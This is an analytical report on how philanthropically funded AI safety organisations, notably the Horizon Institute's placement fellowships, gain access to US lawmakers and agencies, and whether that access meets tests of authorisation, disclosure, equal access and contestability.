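# How AI safety networks gain access to governments, and whether that access is democratically accountable

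## The AI safety network, its money and four tests of accountability

The AI safety network is a loose set of funders, nonprofits, think tanks and researchers who prioritize catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) over the technology's other problems. Funding and shared staff connect them. The network has no membership list or head office, so its boundaries are unclear, and some people in it would object to the label.

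The network reaches governments in three ways. It funds placement fellowships, in which an outside body recruits and trains specialists and usually pays them while they work in a lawmaker's office or an agency. People from the network advise or work in the bodies that governments have created to deal with AI. Its think tanks and researchers brief legislators and officials in private. Critics on the left, on the right and inside the network object that this gives a small, well-funded group influence that the public neither granted nor saw. Some add that the group has financial ties to the AI companies.

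### The worry and the movement behind it

The network's thinking centres on existential risk, which here means the risk that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently ruins its future. Coefficient Giving, the network's main funder, lists misuse, accidents, loss of control and drastic change to society as the ways this might happen in its *AI Program Update* (2025). Loss of control means, roughly, that people can no longer correct AI systems or switch them off.

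People can work on such an outcome without thinking it likely. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalled the original argument from about ten years earlier, which was that the probability was low but the outcome was so large that it justified the attention.

That way of reasoning comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare were typical early causes. Part of the movement then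 turned to AI. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, explains that this shift was strongest among "longtermists", who hold that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority.

Many people in the network's organisations do not call themselves effective altruists. Berger told Smith that the label has "a lot of baggage" and that many of Coefficient Giving's staff come from outside effective altruism, though the organisation still pays for much of the movement's infrastructure. Part of the baggage comes from Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who championed the movement and damaged its reputation when he was convicted of fraud. Trump administration officials added to it when they began attacking the movement by name in September 2026.

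People who reject the effective altruism label may still have connections to the movement. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) describes Daniel Colson, a think-tank founder who was distancing himself from effective altruism but had earlier co-directed a project to start student groups for it at every college. Funding and employment seem a safer guide to people's connections than how they describe themselves.

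The same caution applies to demographics. Forlini cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which 70% leaned left, 68.8% were male, 75% were white and the average age was 32.4. That movement overlaps with the network, but the network's own staff may differ. The network's members also do not share one doctrine. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) told readers of its staff's writings on AI that it had no institutional view and that its staff and grantees often disagreed.

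### The main funder

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a philanthropy centre at Stanford University, that the couple set up a project with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, instead of hiring staff for their own foundation, Good Ventures. That project grew into Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly to signal that it now also serves other donors, who gave more than $200 million that year. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it first funded AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT was released.

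For some time, the sums were modest by the standards of large foundations. Matsakis put Open Philanthropy's total spending on harms from future AI at more than $330 million over about eight years to October 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and says the organisation expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. As recently as March, its chief executive, Berger, had warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not rise dramatically during the year. By September, Smith reported that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, so AI now accounts for about half.

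The figures behind the billion cover technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting and training people for the field. They include no separate total for policy, so the billion is not a budget for influencing governments. Coefficient Giving also funds policy work. Its 2025 update lists AI governance and policy beside technical research, and it recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. It is hard to establish from outside how much it spends on policy. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 round-up on the effective altruists' own forum, relied on Coefficient Giving's public grants because its compiler did not know the total of the non-public ones.

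Several kinds of organisation live on this money:

- Research groups, such as Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control and has recently received more than $70 million over two years. A new alignment research organisation called Resolution received $160 million, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far.
- Bodies that measure AI progress, such as Epoch AI, with $68 million over three years.
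- Training programmes. MATS, which prepares people for careers in AI safety, began with five fellows and a $250,000 grant in 2019 and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100.
- Think tanks and advocacy groups. Matsakis named the Center for a New American Security, the Center for AI Safety and Rethink Priorities, which in turn paid for a newer body, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

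The network also includes the placement bodies, of which the Horizon Institute is the best known, and some groups that took no money from Moskovitz and Tuna. Eric Gastfriend told Matsakis that he was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation entirely himself, and Colson's Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. By October 2023, Colson's institute had met with two dozen lawmakers.

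The research grants also matter for access, though less directly. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, and according to Berger's letter, they make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some government institutes. Berger also told Smith that regulators could later hire people from the technical groups that philanthropy supports. Someone whose technical training was paid for by a grant may therefore become an official a few years later, even if no one planned the grant as a way of influencing policy.

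The funder also decides quickly. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The funder approved one $10 million grant, for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. A private foundation is free to work like this, and speed is one of its advantages over a ministry. But a public agency committing $352 million in a month would need an appropriation from elected politicians and could expect an audit.

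### Why governments took the help

The network could offer staff and advice because it had money. Officials' own resources help explain why they accepted.

Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports 1,346 AI bills in 48 US states in 2026, as well as a federal draft of nearly 270 pages. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff arrive with no direction except that their boss "wants to do something on AI."

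Congress once had its own source of expertise, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and which produced about 750 reports in 23 years. Committee heads requested the reports and a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators approved them, so elected politicians controlled both steps. Congress abolished the office in the 1990s as part of Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. The office then cost $22 million a year, about $45 million in today's money.

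The nearest replacement is a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog over federal spending. The team has grown from 49 people in 2019 to more than 100, but the GAO as a whole is shrinking. In April 2026 Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, told senators that the GAO would have 10.2% fewer full-time posts than at the end of fiscal 2024, or 3,210, even if Congress granted the 5.9% funding increase it was requesting. Brown's list of the GAO's technology assessments since 2019 includes eight with AI in the title, on subjects such as medical diagnostics, drug development and the training of generative models, but no title refers to catastrophic risk. Will (2026), in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*, reports that the GAO's strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 includes hiring AI specialists.

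Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, told a House subcommittee that the House's AI Center of Excellence had run without dedicated staff or funding, and that staff in every training session said they felt behind. Wilson asked for $1 million to set up a six-person office, arguing that Congress could not govern AI "from a position of institutional dependency". Wilson's employer, the POPVOX Foundation, runs on philanthropic money, so this advice also came from a group that depends on outside funders. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house research arm, tried AI on its backlog of bill summaries and found that less than 3% of the results met its standards. According to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026), the service told a House panel that $1.6 million would help it hire AI-focused staff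 and obtain a specialised, confidential model.

Members' own offices have also lost junior staff. Awan's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* counted about 1,883 staff assistants and legislative correspondents or aides in the House in 2016 and 1,574 in 2025, a fall of roughly 16%. Interns and other temporary staff now make up about 19% of the workforce in members' offices, close to the 21% who are legislative staff. Because these offices already rely on people who leave after a few months, their staff will not find a visiting fellow unusual.

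Congressional staff give a more mixed account. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, cites a 2016 survey in which 81% of senior staff called access to high-quality nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had. The Fulcrum, citing the Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024), reported that in later surveys the share very satisfied with such expertise inside the legislative branch rose from 12% in 2022 to 32% in 2023. Access to expertise may therefore have been improving as the AI think tanks arrived. But the question covered expertise of every kind, and two-thirds of senior staff were still less than very satisfied.

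More than 19,500 technology, data and telecommunications employees left the US executive branch in 2025, according to official data in Nextgov's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). GAO (2026) found that 18 of 22 major agencies shrank by more than 10% that year. The government is now trying to rehire. In August 2026 its personnel office told agencies to build their staffing plans around technology recruiting, according to Newhouse's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (2026).

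These departures cannot have opened the routes, because the network was already well established in Washington by 2023. But they probably made outside help harder to turn down.

The shortage was also partly a choice. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, sees privately funded fellowships as broadly positive, but asked Transformer why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". Transformer quotes an estimate that a modern Office of Technology Assessment might cost around $100 million, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026. Germany, by contrast, kept its equivalent office, which helped it publish a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch, and Britain exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits. Berger thinks such government institutes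 have nonetheless struggled to keep staff, and that philanthropy should build expertise until the state is ready.

Outside advice is also common. Harvard's Belfer Center lists think tanks, universities, lobbyists, industry associations and temporary fellows among Congress's ordinary sources on science and technology. It is more useful to ask on what terms governments receive the advice.

### Four tests

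The following sections apply four tests: authorisation, disclosure, equal access and contestability. The list was compiled for this report from ordinary democratic theory, which holds that voters should be able to remove the people who decide, that public business should be visible, that citizens count equally, and that decisions should be open to argument before they bind anyone. No law lists the four together, and another writer might add a fifth.

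For example, a small town's council might be deciding whether to close the high street to cars when a cycling charity offers to lend it a traffic engineer for a year, free of charge.

The authorisation test is whether someone answerable to voters chose to grant the access and made the decision that followed. The council passes if its elected members vote to accept the engineer and later vote on the closure themselves. It fails if a clerk brings in the engineer unasked and the resulting plan goes straight to the contractors. The result is less clear if councillors properly accept the engineer but then approve whatever the engineer drafts without reading it.

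The disclosure test is whether residents can learn who had access, who paid them and what they advised. The council passes if its website names the engineer and the charity and publishes the engineer's memo. It fails if residents find out from a newspaper two years later that the charity was paying the engineer's salary. If the website names the charity but the council withholds the memo, it passes only in part.

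Equal access requires that people with rival views can get a comparable hearing. They need not win, and the council need not give every shopkeeper a desk. Shopkeepers would have comparable access if they got an hour with the same officials and saw the same traffic counts, but not if they got three minutes each at a public meeting while the engineer worked down the corridor from those officials all year.

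The test of contestability is whether people can challenge the advice in public before a decision becomes hard to reverse. If a council publishes a draft road plan six weeks before the vote, someone has time to commission a rival traffic count. Even full disclosure fails the test if it comes after workmen have dug up the road.

The tests don't measure whether the engineer is right, since good advice can arrive by a bad route and elected people can openly choose bad advice. Nor do they measure popularity, which matters because Berger defends philanthropy to Smith as a backer of "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical case but would not win a majority vote. This is easy to accept as a reason to fund vaccines or research, since nobody needs a majority's permission to publish a paper. It is harder to accept as a reason to fund people who work in the offices where laws are written.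 A majority may now be worried about AI risk, as Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But a voter who shares that fear can still want to know who is paying the person who drafts the bill.

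## How a privately paid fellow reaches a lawmaker's office or an agency

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known placement fellowship in the AI safety network. Its co-founder and executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, previously recruited staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot recalled meeting people there who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them some AI. Horizon, which trained its first cohort in 2022, instead chooses people who know a technology, teaches them how Washington works and pays their salaries while they work elsewhere.

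Most of the fellows specialise in AI or biotechnology. Their hosts have included the Departments of Commerce and State, the Senate Commerce Committee, and think tanks as different as the Foundation for American Innovation and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

### From application to desk

In the summer of 2026, an engineer with five years' experience who wanted to work on AI policy in Congress could have found Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort on a university careers page, such as Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). A year earlier, the effective altruism movement's opportunities board also listed Horizon's call, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, under "AI safety & policy", among other headings.

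Horizon asks applicants for expertise in a technology but not for policy experience, and it accepts "deep self-study" as evidence of expertise. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. Applications were due by 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November.

If Horizon makes an offer, the engineer trains part-time and remotely from January to March 2027 while keeping a day job. The course covers how the federal government works, memo writing and policy analysis. It ends with a weekend in Washington, where the fellows meet dozens of people who work in the field.

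Matching follows in April and May. The engineer decides which offices to approach. Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps the engineer prepare for interviews. The host office decides whom it wants. Horizon says that most fellows get several offers and that nearly all find a place. Zwetsloot has said that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular congressional offices.

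That seems a fair account of the matching, but the match rate matters too. If almost everyone Horizon selects gets a placement in Washington, then Horizon's selection is the decisive step, and host offices choose only among people it has already picked. On the authorisation test, an official approved each placement in government, but nobody answerable to voters helped choose the pool.

The engineer would start around the summer of 2027. Horizon would pay a salary of $130,000, a $17,000 stipend for benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 towards moving costs. The fellowship lasts a year and the engineer may be able to renew it for a second. Horizon also runs a faster programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which Ogar (2026) describes in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*. It sends people with relevant experience to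 executive branch offices to work on AI security, as soon as possible and without the months of training. The two programmes offered these terms in 2026:

| Programme and level | Typical experience | Salary | Where fellows work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship, junior | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | Think tanks only |
| Horizon Fellowship, fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | Congress, agencies or think tanks |
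| Horizon Fellowship, senior | 12 years or more | $190,000 or more | Congress, agencies or think tanks |
| AI Rapid Response, fellow | 2 to 6 years or more | $170,000 to $200,000 or more | Executive branch |
| AI Rapid Response, senior | 10 to 15 years or more | From $250,000 | Executive branch |

Pay has risen since 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that year that Horizon tried not to pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse an ordinary government salary. The rapid response salaries are hard to reconcile with that aim, though Horizon designed that programme to fill urgent gaps, not to start careers.

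### Who directs the work

Horizon says that the host organisation fully supervises and directs a fellow's work, while Horizon's staff check in occasionally to offer professional support and career advice. Several host offices gave the same account to Politico, whose investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) first brought the programme to wide attention. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, said the office's fellow always worked under senior aides and that the senator was "the decider of the policy". The House Science Committee said its fellow worked under the direction of policy staff.

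There is no good reason to doubt these statements, but they don't show how much a supervisor can check. In *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, Irwin (2026) found that no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. In most offices the person who handles AI also handles several other subjects, and technical knowledge tends to come from committee staff. Moran, a Texas Republican, plans to recruit an AI fellow to the office's own staff for the Congress that begins in January 2027, and Irwin could find no other member who had done so.

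So the engineer may well know more about AI than anyone else in the office. A legislative director can tell the engineer which bill to work on and can reject a draft, but will find it much harder to judge whether the draft defines a dangerous model sensibly. The councillors in the high street example had the same problem. It matters here because Open Philanthropy's web page on the programme said fellows would be "drafting legislation" and educating members and colleagues about technology.

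### What happens afterwards

Fellows are meant to stay on, and Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government, including at the State Department and the Department of War. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its fellow full-time. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an earlier assessment by the donor adviser Founders Pledge, put the figure at 100% when Horizon had placed just over 50 people. The assessment relied partly on interviews with fellows and others in Washington, and Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to its donors.

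Both percentages count a job at a think tank as a success, so neither measures how many people stayed in government jobs. When a committee hires a fellow, it pays the salary from its own public budget, and outside money no longer funds the work. The fellow was still introduced through Horizon, but the committee's decision to hire them is an ordinary one.

Counts of fellows differ according to what Horizon includes. Its 2025 cohort had 27 fellows, its largest until then, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. In January 2026, Horizon reported more than 80 full-time placements since 2022 in a job advert on MisuJob, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). By July, it was describing a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni, which may include people who had not yet started work.

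In November 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The rest of the roughly 80 fellows went to agencies and think tanks.

A donor who pays for a dozen fellows gets more reach than the small number suggests, though, because placements cluster in the offices that work on AI. In October 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was relying on Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and all three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing system for AI developers, had a fellow whose previous job was at OpenAI. Horizon need not have planned this, since senators who are writing AI bills are the ones who want AI specialists, and specialists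 want to work for them. The party split answers the charge that Horizon works for one party, but it doesn't show whether offices sceptical of catastrophic risk have had similar help.

### The money behind the salary

In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside about $2.9 million for Horizon's first cohort. Zwetsloot did not yet have a legal entity, so the founders ran the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, the funder's spokesperson, told Politico that even then Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows".

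Horizon then became a separate nonprofit and spent $2.66 million in its first independent year. In 2023 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave it $11.8 million. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Horizon has other donors, as it says, but the Good Ventures grant made up about 39% of that total. The filings come out late, so the share may have changed.

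Some of the remaining money is harder to trace. The Examiner reported that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation had given Horizon millions of dollars. The foundation manages donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives it money, takes the tax deduction, and later recommends where the money should go. Tax filings then list the foundation, not the donor, as the source.

Horizon's policy is to refuse money from anyone who appears to want the fellowship to produce specific policy outcomes, and it says that it works independently of its donors. This would exclude a chip company that wanted a particular export rule, but not a donor who wanted more people in government to understand advanced AI and expected that understanding it would lead most of them to worry about it. That motive is not improper, but it still reflects a view about policy.

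### The law covers agencies, not Congress

Politico said the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill or in the federal government, and the Examiner repeated this in 2025. The claim is right about agencies but looks wrong for congressional offices.

The act allows temporary exchanges of staff between a "federal agency" and outside bodies such as state governments and universities. The definition of a federal agency, published on GovInfo (2018), the government's library of official documents, covers executive agencies, military departments, courts, and several named bodies that serve Congress, including the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden. The list includes the defunct Office of Technology Assessment, but no House or Senate office and no committee. The government's personnel office may add "similar agencies"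 of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal staff is not much like the bodies already listed. The current regulation on eCFR, the online code of federal rules, has the same list.

The act is useful for a fellow going to the Commerce Department because its rules on staff from state governments also apply to staff from an "other organization", which includes eligible nonprofits, according to *Assignments to and from States* on OpenJurist. Under the text on GovInfo, the agency can either appoint the fellow for the agreed period, outside the usual competitive hiring, or treat the fellow as on detail, meaning on loan. An appointed fellow is entitled to government pay. A fellow on loan stays with the home organisation, which fits Horizon's practice of paying the salary itself. Horizon's call for applicants names no legal authority, so some of its agency placements may rest on other powers.

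A person on loan to an agency takes on most of the duties of a civil servant. They are bound by the rules on gifts, political activity, financial disclosure, procurement and confidential information, and by the criminal conflict-of-interest laws. According to the federal housing department's web page *Federal Criminal Conflict of Interest Laws*, employees may not represent anyone else before the government or work on official matters that will affect their own or their spouse's finances. A fellow with a large holding of Nvidia shares would generally have to stay out of decisions on chip exports. The ban also covers matters that affect the finances of an outside employer, which for someone on loan would normally be Horizon.

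These laws deal with money, and they do not stop a fellow from working on a subject that a donor to the fellow's employer has strong opinions about. The public also learns little from them, since most staff below the senior ranks file their financial disclosures confidentially.

Congress has its own rules, and the criminal ban on working on matters that affect one's own finances does not cover its staff. When someone works in the Senate for more than four weeks on outside pay, Rule 41 requires their supervisor to report the source and amount to the Ethics Committee. A full-time fellow who stays for more than 90 days in a year must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The House relies on guidance from its Ethics Committee, which lets offices accept fellows from established educational programmes. The fellows' duties should not benefit the sponsoring organisation, other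 than through what the fellow learns.

These rules work less well for our engineer than they first appear to. The Senate report would identify Horizon, which pays the salary, rather than Good Ventures, which funds Horizon. The House guidance depends on what counts as a benefit to the sponsor. Hardly any bill could benefit Horizon, which takes no positions on policy, but a bill on catastrophic AI risk might count as a benefit if Good Ventures is treated as the sponsor.

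### The objections of Stretton and Skaggs

Tim Stretton, who directed the congressional oversight initiative at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made the broader objection in 2023. He told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. "That is a conflict of interest," he said, describing the programme as the AI industry inserting its own staffers into Congress.

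The last part is overstated, because Open Philanthropy was a grant-maker and Horizon's fellows do not work for AI companies. But there were financial ties to those companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and Levine called it "misguided" to think that money motivated the funder or its grantees.

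Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", that it does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and that its fellows disagree about those risks. Horizon told the Examiner in 2025 that it does "not take or advance particular policy positions" and that its fellows span the political spectrum. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that fellows who have worked at AI companies do not necessarily support them, and that some former employees are quite critical.

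A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022, while it still oversaw the programme, complicates the claim about screening. Its intended applicants included people who shared the funder's "interests in global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. It also valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. By the time Politico looked, that language no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship.

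Nothing in the passage excludes sceptics. But a programme can attract like-minded people through the wording of its call and the places where it advertises, and a worried applicant reading that sentence in 2022 would have felt welcome. There is little evidence of what the fellows think. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that they hold a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism, and the Examiner reported that some had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments and against heavy regulation. The essays are better evidence because anyone can read them, but they don't show how common such views are among a hundred people.

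Horizon's answer, even if true, does not address Stretton's point, because Stretton's rule depends on what the funder wants. A fellow with no opinions would still break it. Taken strictly, though, the rule would mean that a donor who cares about AI could pay only for fellows who work on other subjects. That would rule out most privately funded fellowships. Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed to other programs, such as TechCongress, that pay for technology fellows in Congress.

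David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman from Colorado who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics for many years, said that using Horizon as the channel suggested an attempt to mask the programme's links to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He said "there should be full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He compared the arrangement to a supposedly independent foundation using money from the pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

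"Mask" is probably too strong a word, because Horizon publishes its fellows' biographies, including that of a fellow who moved from OpenAI to Blumenthal's office, and Open Philanthropy had its own page about the programme. But Skaggs had a point about money. When Politico asked what share of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot did not answer, and Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant because the figure was "in flux". Tax filings could later give the public a partial answer, but by then many of those fellows would have finished their placements. On the disclosure test, Horizon therefore does well at naming its fellows but poorly at disclosing their funding in time.

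### Programmes that stop short of a placement

Newer programmes prepare people for policy work without placing them in an office. Horizon runs one, the Career Accelerator, a part-time remote programme with mentoring and career funding of up to $100,000, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's newsletter, *Launchpad*. The money can support someone between jobs. According to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), the programme suits, among others, mid-career people who need support for 3 to 12 months and academics who want to do policy projects alongside their research. Horizon directs anyone who mainly wants a full-time placement to its main fellowship.

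GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, brings fellows to Washington for a season. Its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) introduces the summer 2026 group, who spent June to August on research projects under expert supervisors. The fellows made contacts and improved their CVs, but they worked for GovAI, not for a government office.

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, aims its fellowship more directly at legislation. In October 2026 it announced an AI safety cohort chosen from 3,700 applicants, in *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). The fellows develop detailed proposals on subjects such as how the government should evaluate frontier models before using them. They don't work in lawmakers' offices, so they have to persuade officials from outside, as other advocates do. The contacts they make may still lead to a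 government job after the fellowship ends.

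## Whether fellows change what their hosts do

People arguing about fellows in Congress tend to conflate three claims: that a fellow was present in an office, that the fellow worked on an AI bill there, and that the fellow made the bill different from what the office would have produced alone. Horizon's published biographies are enough to establish the first. The second is harder to establish because the fellow or someone from the office has to describe the work. The third requires evidence of what the office would have done without the fellow, and none of the reporting on the cases below contains any.

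### The offices in 2023

For *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico asked four senators' offices and two committees about their Horizon fellows and got quite different answers.

| Host | The host's account | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Martin Heinrich | The fellow worked on AI under senior aides, and the senator decided policy | Which bills the fellow worked on |
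| Senator Mike Rounds | No reply to repeated requests | What the fellow did day to day |
| Senator Todd Young | A biosecurity fellow with "limited involvement" in AI policy, busier with the senator's seat on a biotechnology commission | What the limited involvement covered |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | The senator makes "independent decisions"; the office would not say whether the fellow was helping with its AI licensing plan | Whether the fellow worked on the plan |
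| House Science Committee | The fellow worked under policy staff on the committee's AI priorities, including innovation and competitiveness | Which texts the fellow drafted, if any |
| Senate Commerce Committee | The fellow worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes some AI research provisions | How much of that work concerned AI |

Fellows were undoubtedly present in all six cases. Photographs also show the Heinrich and Rounds fellows at the Senate's AI Insight Forum in September 2023, a meeting of senators, technology executives and researchers that was closed to the press and public. Their attendance is some evidence that they worked on AI, but it doesn't show what they advised.

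The accounts of the fellows' work come from press officers, who have good reason to play down a fellow's role, but they are more specific than the charge that fellows were writing AI law. Young's fellow mostly worked on something other than AI law, and the Commerce Committee's fellow mainly worked on a law about semiconductors and research. Only Blumenthal's office both had an AI proposal of the kind critics feared and declined to say whether its fellow was involved.

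Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, published that proposal with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Their framework would require companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Many others were recommending licensing at the time, including researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with funding from Open Philanthropy. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had already urged Congress to license developers, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Since Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI, proof that the fellow shaped the plan would not show whether the idea came from the AI safety network, the company or neither.

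The plan did not lead to a licensing law. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for national security assessments of the most advanced models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. That month the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found that users could bypass their safeguards, but this was an agency decision about exports with no visible link to the 2023 framework. Congress was still debating the terms of a general law in August 2026, when *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee session on that bill in September, with new language on containing AI systems. If the fellow did help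 Blumenthal, the help affected what two senators proposed but did not change federal law.

### Senator Banks and the GAIN AI Act

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act. The bill would have made American chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to US customers before selling them to China and certain other countries. Many people in the effective altruism movement support limits on chip exports to China, so the bill matched a policy that the fellowship's backers might like.

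The Washington Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no response. The Examiner reported that, while the fellow was there and before the bill existed, the office worked with the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. So the fellow was there when Banks's office was taking up the subject, but the report doesn't show whether the fellow worked on the letters or was still there when the staff drafted the bill.

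Horizon has said more about two other fellows. In published profiles, it described one, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as "supporting export controls", and the other, at the Commerce Department bureau that administers those controls, as researching whether they could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government. These profiles are the best public evidence that fellows worked on a policy that matters to the network, because Horizon had no reason to invent this work.

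There are several reasons for the GAIN AI Act that don't involve a fellow. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes it as a response to Trump's decision to allow exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, after Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied him at Mar-a-Lago. The idea of reserving chips for Americans also predated the bill. *GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the bill would revive key features of the Biden administration's "diffusion rule", which aimed to keep at least half of American chip companies' AI-related production for domestic users. The Trump administration withdrew that rule before companies had to comply with it. Banks also needed little persuading. Press coverage reposted by his office (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025) called him one of the leading China hawks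 in Congress, with several earlier bills aimed at the Chinese Communist Party.

Outside advocates also supported the bill publicly. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025) disputed Nvidia's claim that chips were not scarce and urged Congress to keep the measure in the NDAA, the annual defence bill. Anyone can read and answer the letter, so it is easier to contest than advice from a fellow.

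Banks would probably have sponsored some bill on chip exports anyway. A fellow could still have influenced how the bill worked, such as whether it banned sales or put American buyers first, and which performance thresholds decided the chips it covered. Those details affect billions of dollars of trade, and senators tend to leave them to staff.

*White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was urging Republican senators to drop the act from the defence bill. The Senate kept it in October 2025, and the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage* welcomed it as a bipartisan amendment. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026) reported that supporters then failed to get it into the final defence package, and that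 Banks was still promoting it in March 2026.

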